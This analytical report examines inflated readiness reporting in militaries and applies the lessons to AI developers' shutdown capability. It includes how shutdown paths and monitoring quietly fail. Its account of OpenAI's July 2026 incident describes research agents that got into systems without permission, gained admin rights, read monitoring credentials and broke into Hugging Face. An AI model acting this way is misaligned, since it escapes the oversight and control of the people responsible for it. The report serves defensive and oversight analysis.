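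The Gulf War provided a stronger comparison. Before the war, the Army mobilised three National Guard combat brigades whose commanders were reporting C-2 and C-3, ratings which meant that the brigades needed no more than 40 days of training to be fully ready for combat. Active Army officers then made their own assessment and planned more than three times as many days, GAO reported in 1994. This was still one group's judgement against another's, and the active officers may have been cautious because they were responsible for the training, but the difference is too large to be explained by rounding. The Department of Defense disputed GAO's wider conclusion that the training ratings in SORTS were unreliable.

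### Rules that people read differently

Readiness reports can be wrong without anyone obviously lying. In *United States Marine Corps Aviation Squadron Aircraft Readiness Reporting* (2018), the DoD Inspector General compared the reports of ten fighter and helicopter squadrons with their maintenance records. A Marine Corps order required squadron commanders to report the "present state" of their aircraft but did not define the term, and nine commanders did not comply. Four commanders used an average of the previous month, one used a seven-day forecast, and the rest picked a particular day, which was the day they submitted the report in only one case.

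These choices can change whether a unit is reported as ready. For example, a hypothetical squadron needs seven working helicopters for its mission. It had nine for three weeks, then four broke down, and it has had five for the past week. Its average over the four weeks is eight. Its mechanics expect to repair three helicopters in the coming week, so its forecast is also eight. Its commander could report the average or the forecast in good faith, but a general who needed the squadron tonight would find only five working helicopters. If a squadron had just finished a large batch of repairs, its average would instead be too low.

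Five of the ten commanders also overstated how many aircraft could fly a mission, by one to three. The auditors found this by comparing two sections of the same readiness report. The section assessing the squadron's tasks included more working aircraft than the section listing its equipment. Anyone with access to the report could have made this comparison without visiting the squadron. The headquarters one level up was supposed to verify the reports within five days, but officials there told the DoD Inspector General that they made only cursory reviews and relied on the commanders to be accurate.

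Four commanders misreported whether they had the equipment for their tasks. Three said they had enough when they did not. The fourth had enough aircraft but reported a shortage for all eight of the squadron's tasks, expecting to be short later. The DoD Inspector General blamed the errors on unclear guidance and weak oversight and accused nobody of dishonesty. The results can't be used to estimate a misreporting rate for Marine aviation as a whole. According to Defense Daily, the auditors picked 11 of 19 squadrons because those were available in the time they had, and one then dropped out because it was changing aircraft.

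The DoD Inspector General originally set out to audit whether squadrons had enough fully mission-capable aircraft, which can perform all their missions. During the audit, the Marine Corps changed its minimum standard to mission-capable, which requires an aircraft to be able to perform only one, and the Inspector General had to abandon the original question. The Marine Corps had a reasonable motive, which was to let commanders give more detail about each aircraft, but the change also meant that a squadron could go from having too few aircraft to having enough without any repairs.

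Vague words cause similar trouble in ground units. In 2011, GAO visited 33 Army and 20 Marine Corps units and asked how they reported. Marine headquarters took a "qualified yes" to mean that a unit had trained for a mission but had no certificate for it. Officials at some units took it to mean that they had not yet trained for the mission but should be able to do it. A planner would treat the two cases very differently. GAO estimated that 94 per cent of Marine commanders who gave this rating had explained it in a comment, so anyone who read the comments could usually find the information.

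Deadlines also made some reports inaccurate. One Army unit briefed its commander in mid-December on the report for 15 January, because the headquarters above needed the data early. A colonel told Wong and Gerras about the same problem with weekly reports. The brigade had to report on Friday, so the battalions reported on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday, and the companies described events that had not happened yet. In the Marine Corps, by contrast, GAO found that units submitted 1,395 of their 2,838 reports (49 per cent) late. More than half of these were late by four days or less, which would seldom matter.

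GAO also found a growing number of reports that seemed to contradict themselves. Of the Army units that rated themselves C-4, or short of resources or training, 14.2 per cent also rated their mission "yes" in January 2009, and 21.5 per cent did so two years later. This combination was illogical under the Army's regulation, which required commanders to explain it, but some did not. The reporting software displayed a warning and accepted the report anyway. These figures do not show which of the two ratings was wrong, or whether a commander had a good reason for both.

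The captain who reported 90 per cent of the vehicles as ready was deceiving headquarters, while a Marine commander who averaged readiness over the month had misread the rule. Both numbers were wrong, but a clear definition of "present state" would correct only the Marine's next report. Deception and error are hard to tell apart from documents alone, so it is better to ask the person who wrote the number how they arrived at it, as the auditors did with the squadron commanders. Someone who misread a rule can usually show the calculation.

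### When commanders adjust the rating

Commanders' discretion is the easiest part of the system to abuse, but it also has uses. In the 1990s, one Army division that would have been among the first to deploy had an overall rating of C-1, although it rated its own chemical and biological defence equipment C-4. The rules permitted this. Units had to report on chemical defence separately, and GAO noted that commanders could raise their overall rating whatever that report contained. The division might well have been ready for most wars, but it was badly equipped for one in which the enemy used gas, and a planner who read only the overall rating would not have known.

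Defence officials told GAO in 1998 that commanders' subjective input was a strength of SORTS because it drew on professional judgement. Twenty years later, the Marine Corps's head of aviation similarly told the DoD Inspector General that maintenance data alone might not accurately show a unit's health or predict how long it would last, and that a commander's assessment was the most important guide to what the unit could do. For example, a commander may know that the unit's best pilot has just left, which maintenance data would not show.

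GAO found ratings both higher and lower than the underlying measures supported. If commanders used their discretion only to look good, nearly all their adjustments would be upwards. GAO did not publish how many went each way, but that count would be very useful to anyone judging a particular organisation, as would the commanders' reasons. An outsider can check a reason like "the unit has newer vehicles than its list requires", but not one like "the unit is highly motivated".

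Rules that remove commanders' discretion sometimes make readiness reports less accurate. From 2010, the Army told units that had just returned from deployment to report C-5, the level for units out of action on orders from above, whatever their real condition. It wanted an easy way to identify units in this phase, which lasted at least six months for active units. Commanders therefore understated readiness by following the regulation. GAO objected that some of these units could still have helped in a civil emergency, and that nobody could tell which ones from the ratings.

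### How summaries lose the bad news

In 1994, GAO found that 28 commands were tracking more than 650 indicators that SORTS did not include, such as staff turnover, maintenance backlogs and morale. The commands generally did not report these indicators to higher levels, only the coarser SORTS ratings.

Staffing totals can also conceal shortages. The Navy counts some junior sailors as filling more senior posts, according to GAO's testimony of March 2025. It also did not track how many sailors assigned to a ship were unavailable because they were ill or on loan to another ship. An engine room that needs four experienced sailors and eight juniors could therefore count as full with two experienced sailors and ten juniors, even if one of the juniors was in hospital. In a GAO survey, 63 per cent of the Navy ships' executive officers who responded said it was moderately to extremely difficult to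 finish repairs at sea with the crew they had.

These problems persist. In March 2026, GAO told the Senate that the Navy had yet to act on 11 recommendations from April 2024 for making its crewing data more reliable. The Navy had only partly agreed with them. Without better data, it cannot know how large its gaps in skill and experience are.

The last summary goes to Congress. In 1998, GAO compared selected briefings for the Pentagon's senior readiness council with the quarterly reports to Congress. The reports accurately reflected the briefings, often word for word, but the briefings were already so condensed that the reports were vague too. One report mentioned that Army personnel readiness was a problem without giving the number of people or units involved. A typical report had fewer than 20 pages, and about two-fifths of it quoted the law, described the reporting process and listed abbreviations.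 That left about a dozen pages and a classified annex to cover more than 9,000 units.

Some bad news does reach senior leaders. The Army's Chinook helicopter missed its availability goal every year from 2015 to 2024, and the Air Force's C-130J transport plane met its goal in only one of those ten years. GAO could report this because the services had set numerical goals and kept recording that they missed them. A fixed goal makes a shortfall hard to disguise in a summary, although it does not guarantee good data. For the Marine Corps's Osprey aircraft, the Pentagon's inspector general found rates between 45 and 58 per cent from 2009 to 2011, against a goal of 82 per cent, and also found that the data were unreliable. Marine Corps Times' *Osprey readiness a challenge years after troubling report* (2015) explains that the public learned of this only when a newspaper obtained the classified report.

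Small upgrades to readiness ratings have a much larger effect when they pass through several levels of summary. In a hypothetical brigade of four battalions, each with four companies, a company counts as ready if it has trained 80 per cent of its essential tasks to standard. A battalion is ready if at least three of its companies are. The brigade is "ready" if all four battalions are, and "ready with limitations" if three are. If only six of the 16 companies meet the standard, and no battalion has more than two of them, an accurate report would rate all four battalions and the brigade as unready.

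In each battalion, one company has trained 78 per cent of its tasks. Its commander expects to finish another task within days and reports 80 per cent. With that figure, two of the battalions count as ready. The third still has only two companies reporting ready, but its commander upgrades the battalion because he remembers how well another company did in last year's exercise. The fourth battalion's commander reports "not ready". Brigade headquarters applies the rule correctly and reports "ready with limitations". The briefing slide at the next level up has only red and green, and a staff officer marks the brigade green.

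| Battalion | Companies really ready | Companies reported ready | Battalion's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Ready |
| Second | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Ready |
| Third | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Ready, after an upgrade |
| Fourth | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Not ready |
| Whole brigade | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 | Ready with limitations, then green |

Four captains rounded up by two percentage points, one battalion commander made a generous assessment, and a staff officer left out two words. As a result, the general sees a slide showing a ready brigade, although ten of its 16 companies are not ready. The thresholds cause much of this distortion. A company at 78 per cent is hardly less ready than one at 80, but once it is reported at 80 it counts as fully ready, and it may lift its battalion over the next threshold too. If the general had received the number of ready companies instead, even the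 inflated figure of ten out of 16 would have prompted questions.

### Germany's Puma vehicles

In Germany, an exercise exposed a gap between reported and actual readiness that years of reporting had not resolved. The Puma is an infantry fighting vehicle, which carries soldiers into battle and supports them with its gun. On 18 March 2021, the chief of the German Army declared an upgraded Puma, together with new equipment for its soldiers, fit to fight. He also recommended it for the NATO force that Germany was to lead in 2023, which had to be ready to deploy at very short notice. Rheinmetall, one of the vehicle's two makers, announced the decision in *German Army declares "System Panzergrenadier" fit to fight* (2021).

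In December 2022, the army took 18 of these Pumas to a firing range for a final check before the NATO duty began on 1 January. All 18 broke down. Their division commander wrote that the number able to fight fell from 18 to zero during the last eight days of training, according to Militarnyi's *The German military faced massive failures of the Puma IFV systems*. The defence minister replaced the 42 Pumas intended for NATO with the Marder, a vehicle that DW's *Puma tanks unusable* (2022) dates to the 1970s.

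Defence Blog quotes an official readiness report for November 2020 to April 2021, the period in which the army chief made the declaration. On average, 54 per cent of Pumas were ready for use, and the best figure was 60 per cent. These figures cover the whole fleet, most of which did not have the upgrade, so they can't be used to predict how the 18 upgraded Pumas should have performed. But a reader who had seen them alongside the words "fit to fight" would have wanted to know how long a company of Pumas could keep going.

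The German Army (2022) defended its earlier judgement in a statement of 28 December, pointing out that it had tested the upgraded vehicle with troops since early 2020, mostly with good results, including a successful round at the same kind of range that September. The manufacturers soon repaired 17 of the 18 vehicles. *Germany sees Puma combat vehicles as great but too iffy for war* (Sprenger, 2023) quotes a Rheinmetall spokesman who called most of the damage trivial. The defence ministry said most of it was small or medium, but also found that there had been a fire inside one vehicle and problems with expensive parts.

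Both sides had a point. "Zero" makes the company sound worse than it was, because a vehicle with a minor fault counts the same as a burnt one. But soldiers in battle could not have sent their vehicles to three repair sites in Germany and waited for the makers. In a translated statement in Joint Forces' *Latest Status of the Schützenpanzer Puma* (2023), the ministry concluded that the Puma worked only when troops, army repair units, project managers and industry cooperated closely. Such cooperation is unlikely in battle. If the earlier tests relied on it, they were too narrow. The September result also makes it unlikely that slow decay since 2021 was the main cause.

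Nothing in this record suggests that the army chief lied. "Fit to fight" is vague enough to describe a vehicle that performs well with its makers close by, even if it can't manage for weeks without them. By December 2022, NATO was relying on the phrase to mean that the vehicle could manage for weeks without its makers.

### Signs a reader can look for

A reader can use the signs below to decide where to ask for more information. Each could have an innocent explanation, so none proves that a report is inflated.

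| What the reader notices | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Every figure is at or near 100 per cent | The requirements are easy | The hours the work takes and the hours people had for it |
| A figure has no date or period | The author assumed that "today" was obvious | A count at a stated hour |
| The overall rating is better than its parts | The author knows something that the data leave out | The written reason, and how often the author has lowered a rating |
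| The same item has different totals in two places | The two sections count different things | The definition behind each total |
| A rating rises just after a change of rules or just before its author leaves | Things really improved | The latest figures under the old rules, and the successor's first rating |
| The words "qualified" or "largely" appear without an explanation | A comment got lost in the summary | The original comment, and whether anyone has watched the task |
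| A problem appears without a number | The number is secret | A range, or the share of units affected |
| People who do the work are gloomier than the report | They are worried about next year | A demonstration of the task now |

An AI developer might report that its staff have completed all their shutdown training and that every drill succeeded. A customer can start checking this with the first row of the table. If the on-call engineers have two hours a month for drills, and the company's list of drills takes five, somebody has been shortening them. The customer can then ask for the least successful drill of the year. A company that keeps honest records should be able to name one, and if it answers that all the drills went equally well, the customer has a reason to look at the log.

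When a report covers many units or systems, checking a few is often enough to reveal inflation. In the invented brigade, ten companies report themselves ready, but four of them are not. An inspector who checks the training records of two of the ten, picked at random, has a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that falls short. Checking three raises the chance to five in six. The inspector should choose the companies, because a brigade commander who knows which four overstated their readiness can easily suggest three others.

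## Checking how far readiness has decayed since the last test

The hotel's fire door worked less well after its March test because of a new carpet. In other organisations, the people who passed a test forget some of what they did or move to other jobs, equipment wears out, and the task may grow. A reader of an old report has to estimate how much of the tested capability is left.

### How fast people forget

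Psychologists measure skill decay by testing people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. They express the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, so they can compare losses on different tasks, such as typing and landing a simulated plane. Someone who was average at the end of training and then loses one standard deviation scores higher than only about a sixth of newly trained people.

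The best-known estimates of skill loss come from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles. People lost almost nothing within a day (0.01 standard deviations) but lost 1.40 standard deviations after more than a year, which would put the average trainee below about 92 per cent of newly trained people. The second figure is shaky. Tatel (2023) points out in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that half of the results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2 per cent, or about four results, from gaps of more than a year.

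Later work found smaller losses. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of training relevant to workplaces, put the average loss at 0.38 and found no clear linear link with the length of the gap. The largest analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers scored accuracy and by 0.06 when they scored speed. People lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after 13 months. Accuracy is probably more important in a shutdown, because an engineer who sends the command to the wrong group of servers may leave the model running, while one who is slow to remember it loses a few minutes.

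That analysis covers skills with a physical component, but stopping a model mostly means remembering steps and typing them. *The Training and Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operator Skills* (Goodwin, Dyer and colleagues, 2007) reports a closer comparison, a U.S. Army experiment with 54 infantry captains who had just taken a two-day course on a computer system that tracks friendly and enemy units on a map. The captains completed 72 per cent of 13 hands-on tasks without error. Eight weeks later, with no chance to practise in between, they completed 62 per cent. They could still send a free-text message as well as before, but on three other tasks, including creating a route, the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points.

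The test was also easier than an emergency, because the captains had no time limit and could open the system's help pages. They got more than a quarter of the tasks wrong on the day the course ended, so a certificate of attendance would have overstated their ability even before they had forgotten anything.

Small losses in accuracy add up when a procedure has many steps. Suppose a shutdown takes ten steps, and a freshly drilled engineer gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the procedure works 82 per cent of the time. If the engineer's accuracy on each step falls to 93 per cent, it works less than half the time.

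People seem to forget emergency procedures especially fast. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes a 1960 experiment on instrument flying in which people forgot more of the procedures than of the steering, and more of the emergency procedures than of those they used in ordinary flight. In a 1972 study of simulated spaceflight, people performed procedures much worse after one month without practice, but their steering held up fairly well for three months. An earlier review that Gawron cites found that people typically regained their old level with less than half the practice they had originally needed, so a refresher drill can be much shorter than the original training.

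The time since someone last practised is a poor guide to what that person can do. When the U.S. Army planned to recall former soldiers, it called up those who had left most recently, assuming they would need the least retraining. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) tested this assumption on volunteers who had left active duty between seven months and more than ten years earlier. Time away had no systematic effect on their written test scores before retraining, how much they gained from five days of retraining, or how well they then did the practical tasks. Aptitude mattered far more. After retraining, 93 per cent of soldiers in the upper half of the Army's aptitude scale reached the standard in the written test, against 47 per cent of those in the lower half.

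A planner who sorted the engineers by date of departure would have learned little about who could be ready within a week. The engineers may still have lost skills, though. All of them had been away for at least seven months, so the fastest forgetting may already have happened, and they took the practical tests straight after retraining.

### The Navy's ships in Japan

On 17 June 2017, the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors, as Professional Mariner reported. On 21 August, the USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten more. Both destroyers belonged to the Navy's Japan-based fleet, where many crews were overdue to prove their skills again.

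A Navy crew has to earn a certification in each main type of work, such as seamanship or air warfare, and renew it periodically. Pendleton (2017) found in *Navy Readiness*, GAO's testimony to the Senate, that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017, up from 7 per cent in January 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months.

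This is a share of certifications, although Defense News' *US Navy worked around its own standards to keep ships underway* (2017) reported it as a share of ships. The share of ships with a problem was higher. Eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare, according to CNN (2017). The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reported that the Fitzgerald had none of its ten certifications and the McCain had four. The Navy objected to these figures.

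The schedule explains much of the decline. Cruisers and destroyers based in the United States were due to spend 26 per cent of their time in dedicated training. Those based in Japan were due to spend 67 per cent deployed, 33 per cent in maintenance and none in dedicated training, so their crews had to "train on the margins", as Navy personnel put it. In 2015 the Pentagon agreed to fix this, but the new schedule for the ships in Japan was still under review in August 2017.

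The equipment was deteriorating too. Ships file a casualty report when equipment is degraded or out of service. In 2009, ships based overseas had a lower daily average of these reports than ships based at home, 13.5 against 15.5. By 2014, the ships based overseas had the higher average, 29.2 against 26.2. Pendleton also found that the Navy put off some deeper maintenance until a ship returned to the United States, generally after seven to ten years.

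The Navy let ships with expired certifications keep sailing through a waiver called a RAMP, a plan for assessing and reducing the risk. The plan was supposed to explain what could go wrong, what the ship would do about it and when the crew would recertify. In practice, it mostly listed the missed training and a schedule for catching up. Once superiors had accepted the plan, the ship counted as available, and anyone who wanted to know when its crew had last passed a seamanship assessment would have to ask separately.

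Defense News found that the fleet had used the waivers routinely and increasingly often for about two years, and that several retired senior officials had never heard of them. Each waiver may have been sensible by itself, since a ship needed for missile defence can reasonably postpone an assessment by a month. But Bryan Clark, a retired submariner, told the outlet that a measure suited to a temporary rise in demand seemed to have become the way the fleet operated. A count of open waivers and their ages would have made this visible long before the collisions.

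Senior officers also had a plausible reason not to check readiness. According to Federal News Network, Admiral Moran, the Navy's second most senior officer, had assumed for many years that the force in Japan was the most proficient because it was "operating all the time", which he called "the wrong assumption". Constant operation maintains only the skills it uses, and a crew can spend months at sea without having to avoid an imminent collision.

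The expired certifications do not fully explain the collisions. An expired certification means that nobody has recently confirmed a skill, and the crew may still have it. The Navy did find serious weaknesses in the crews. According to Marine Link, the sailors operating the McCain's steering and propulsion systems did not know them well enough. But the assessments hardly tested crews in heavy traffic or emergencies, so a crew could have renewed its seamanship certification on time and still been unprepared. The Navy also lent sailors to other ships without always checking that they were qualified on the equipment there, so a sailor could have been unable to do the job without having forgotten anything.

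### The arithmetic of an idle safety device

A company's broken shutdown command goes unnoticed because nobody is using it, unlike a broken chat service, which customers complain about within minutes. Fire doors and emergency valves can also break without anyone noticing. Engineers call this a hidden fault, and they look for it with a proof test, a periodic test of a safety device that is normally idle. How often the device will be broken when someone needs it depends on how quickly faults arise and how often people test it.

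Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate *r* per week, and someone tests the device every *T* weeks and repairs whatever is wrong. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the device still works is e^(−rt). With *r* = 0.02, for example, that is about 98 per cent after one week and 96 per cent after two. Adding up this chance over the whole interval gives the expected number of working weeks, (1 − e^(−rT))/r. Dividing by *T* gives the share of time that the device works, and the rest is the average chance that it is broken:

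1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

When *rT* is small, this is close to *rT*/2. The chance of a fault during the interval is then about *rT*, and a fault is about equally likely to arise at any point, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval.

At a rate of 0.02 a week, a fault takes 50 weeks to appear on average, but annual testing gives much worse results than you might expect from that average.

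| Time between tests | Average chance that the device is broken | Chance just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1% | 2% |
| 4 weeks | 4% | 8% |
| 13 weeks | 12% | 23% |
| 52 weeks | 38% | 65% |

With yearly tests, the device is broken more than a third of the time, and by the end of the year it is more likely to be broken than not. Testing every four weeks reduces the share of time it is broken to 4 per cent. The shortcut *rT*/2 works well for the shorter intervals but would give 52 per cent for yearly tests, which is too high because the shortcut ignores that a broken device cannot break again.

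The formula holds only if each test finds every fault. Suppose a quarter of faults are ones the test cannot find, such as faults at a cloud partner when the team rehearses only on its own servers. These arise at a rate of 0.005 a week and accumulate despite monthly tests. The chance that at least one is present is 23 per cent a year after the last complete test and 41 per cent after two years.

The 4 per cent average for four-weekly tests also depends on faults being repaired immediately. If each repair takes two weeks, the average rises to about 7 per cent. The increase is less dangerous than it looks, because the company knows about the fault during those two weeks and can slow down risky work.

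A third assumption, that the fault rate is constant, is doubtful for AI systems. Faults probably come in bursts, when a company launches a model or moves to new servers. Emergencies may come at the same times. A new model could behave unexpectedly and also be missing from the list of models that the stop command covers. The shutdown path could then be much more likely to be broken when the company needs it than on an average day of the year.

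### What can break an AI shutdown path

Suppose a developer's last test, in April, showed that its on-call engineer could stop every copy of its models on the company's own servers within 40 minutes. By September, the company has released a new model, but nobody has added it to the list of model names that the stop command uses, so the command misses it. The command also misses a checkpoint of the old model that a research team is running under the team's own project name.

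In June, the company ran short of computing power and rented servers from a second host. The on-call engineer has no password for them. In July, the security team reduced the number of people with administrator rights, which was good practice, but it also restricted the account that the stop command uses. In August, an update to the data centre software changed how it restarts programs, so the copies that the command does stop will be running again two minutes later.

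The staff have changed too. Four of the 12 engineers who take turns on call took part in the April test, and one of them has since left. If a new engineer has filled the vacancy, only three of the 12 have ever carried out a shutdown, so there is a one-in-four chance that the person on call on any given night has done it before. Those three last did it five months ago.

The most dangerous fault in this example would be in the confirmation step, because the other faults would show up when someone tried to stop the model. If the screen that counts running copies gets its data only from the original servers, the engineer would send the command, see the count fall to zero and report that the model is off while copies on the rented servers keep running.

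All these people were doing their jobs properly, and each change would pass an ordinary check because the model kept serving customers. When a system's settings gradually depart from the documented ones, engineers call it configuration drift. It is hard to avoid when several teams can change the same system, and harder when a cloud partner makes some of the changes and has no reason to tell the developer. The settings may also differ across the system from the start. In the research environment where OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests in 2026, network rules were stricter for some workloads than for others, so a successful check on one workload would not have shown that the rest would pass.

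A shutdown can also become a larger task than the one tested. An engineer who stopped 20 agents in April may face 2,000 in September, some of which have started jobs on other systems. The same command might still work but take hours longer to finish.

### Counting changes as well as months

Since most of these faults come from changes, the number of changes since the last test is usually more informative than the date of that test. Suppose each change to the systems involved has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the shutdown path. If one company tested its path six months ago and has made five such changes since, the chance that at least one of them broke it is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent. If another company tested three weeks ago but has made 60 changes since, the chance is about 45 per cent, so a customer who compared only the test dates would wrongly trust the second company more.

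A rate of roughly 0.02 faults a week could come from a company making two relevant changes a week, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a fault. If the company starts making 20 changes a week, the rate rises to 0.2, and testing every four weeks leaves the path broken 31 per cent of the time instead of 4 per cent. To get back to 4 per cent, it would need to test about every three days. A rule such as "test after every eight relevant changes" would adjust the testing interval automatically.

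A company can estimate its risk per change by dividing the number of faults its tests have found by the number of changes it made over the same period. A company that has found no faults could still be at risk. If the true risk were 3 per cent per change, the company would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making 100 changes without a fault.

Changes also differ greatly in risk. Correcting a spelling mistake on the company's website has no effect on the shutdown path, while moving a model to a new host could break several parts of it at once. A raw count of all changes is therefore a poor measure of how far readiness has decayed. The changes worth counting are new models and checkpoints, new hosts, altered permissions, updates to the software that starts and stops programs, and turnover among on-call staff. A company that cannot list which of these have happened since its last test does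 not know how much of the test result still applies.

The date of the last test still matters because some decay happens even when nobody touches the system. Engineers forget procedures, and passwords and security certificates can expire on a fixed day. A company that has changed nothing for a year should still repeat the test. The count of changes will also miss any that a cloud partner makes without notice, so a developer whose model runs on a partner's servers needs either the partner's own record of changes or more frequent tests there.

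## Comparing claims with the AI stops of 2026

Two leading developers had to carry out real stops in the summer of 2026. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two strongest models, and in July, OpenAI had to halt its own agents after they had broken into Hugging Face. The two stops can be compared by how long each step of the shutdown path took, from noticing the problem to confirming that the stop had worked.

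### The order to Anthropic

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter in which the Commerce Department, using export controls, told it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national in or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was a widely available model built on Mythos 5, with safeguards to prevent users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter and announces that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

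When access ended is less certain. Anthropic's statement described the cut-off as still under way. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, which Fortune published at 12:25 am, put it late on Friday, so the models went off at most about seven hours after the letter arrived, and possibly much sooner. The next afternoon, almost exactly 24 hours after the letter arrived, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that all customers had lost access.

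CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic argued that the directive's scope left it no other way to comply, and the argument is convincing for that evening. A company can usually estimate which country a request comes from, but the order was about nationality, so it covered a French student in Ohio but not an American on holiday in Rome. Business customers are harder still to check, because thousands of a bank's employees may use one account. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, published after the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality.

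Anthropic therefore lacked information about its users. If it had already checked their passports, it could have kept serving the Americans. This matters for judging other shutdown claims, because a developer that can only stop serving everyone will hesitate longer than one that can cut off a particular group. Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models, so an order covering all its models would have been much more disruptive.

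Anthropic also could not have fixed the problem instead of cutting off access. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) relays reports that the order followed a document from Amazon, which had told the administration about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. But the government's letter gave no details, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. The company thought the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak.

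It is unclear whether the stop reached every copy. Anthropic wrote that it was removing access "for all users", which, taken literally, includes people who use its models through a cloud company. But it named no cloud partner in the statement and did not explain who would switch off any copies there or how it would check. The order required Anthropic to bar its foreign staff but allowed American staff to continue, and Anthropic did not say whether they did.

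The episode is good evidence that Anthropic can cut off a model's customers within an evening, but not that it can shut a model down in the strict sense, because complying with the order did not require that. It also tested only part of the shutdown path, because other people had noticed the supposed danger and the government had decided that Anthropic must act. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day, so the episode did not test whether the company would stop a model voluntarily.

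### The warnings OpenAI had before 19 July

No outsider ordered OpenAI to stop anything in July, so its staff had to notice the problem and decide what to do themselves. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the break-in. The company's technical report, published on 26 August, gives a timeline that is often precise to the minute, and it is unflattering enough to be fairly credible.

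The first signs came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared service and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July incidents did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI reports that they were not even aware the message board existed.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using the shared service to pass messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

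OpenAI does not say why the responders let the run continue. Plausibly, they took signs of hacking as expected behavior because the evaluation measured how well a model could hack. Any on-call engineer would find that mistake hard to avoid at short notice. But the responders had already established that the agents were using an internal service in a way nobody intended, and they could have stopped the run while they found out how far this went.

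The next chance came a week later. Late on 4 July, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC the next day and found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

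The responders acted quickly on 5 July. The mistake was restarting the evaluations before anyone had connected the crash with what the internal team had seen in May. A shutdown claim often covers only stopping the system, but restarting it can completely undo the stop. OpenAI's promised rules on who may approve a restart address this weakness if they also require that person to look at earlier warnings.

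If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June, two weeks before the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, the break-in might still have happened. Without the information from May, OpenAI could well have restarted the evaluation after a few repairs, as it did on 7 July.

The break-in lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July.

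OpenAI described these missed chances in two ways on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a failure, since the first treats the delay as bad luck. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quoted the milder wording, although its own summary was that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

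### From the alert to the last checkpoint

The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the monitoring tool detected unusual use of credentials. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI does not say when anyone ordered the stop, so readers cannot tell how much of the delay was spent investigating, finding someone with authority or working out which programs to stop.

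During those hours, at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder might be able to use such credentials to interfere with the monitoring that responders rely on. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, agents solved the evaluation's challenge. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI introduced afterwards, the teams would have had to pause the activity by 12:33 if the alert had counted as a page and they could not show that it was false.

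12:03 UTC on 19 July was just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, and the incident of 5 July on the Sunday after Independence Day. OpenAI does not blame the timing for any delay, and it may have had people on duty elsewhere. But a developer that rehearses only on weekday mornings has not practised responding to weekend alerts like these three.

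Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, but OpenAI does not say when the last run ended. It had blocked all new launches of the evaluation by 20 July. Responders also had to undo what the agents had done. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. One of the accounts had existed for about eight hours, more than seven of them after responders began stopping the runs. Killing the programs would not have been enough, because another agent can use an account like that long after the agent that created it has stopped.

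At first, OpenAI stopped only one evaluation, and the research model could still run in other work. OpenAI writes that by 23 July all workloads involving the model's family "were reported shut down", and that it had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a model to get answers) related to the main research model and to models derived from it. It is unclear what was left to stop if the 23 July report was right. The earlier report may have covered only the jobs that staff knew about, or the later step may have been a formal ban on starting new jobs.

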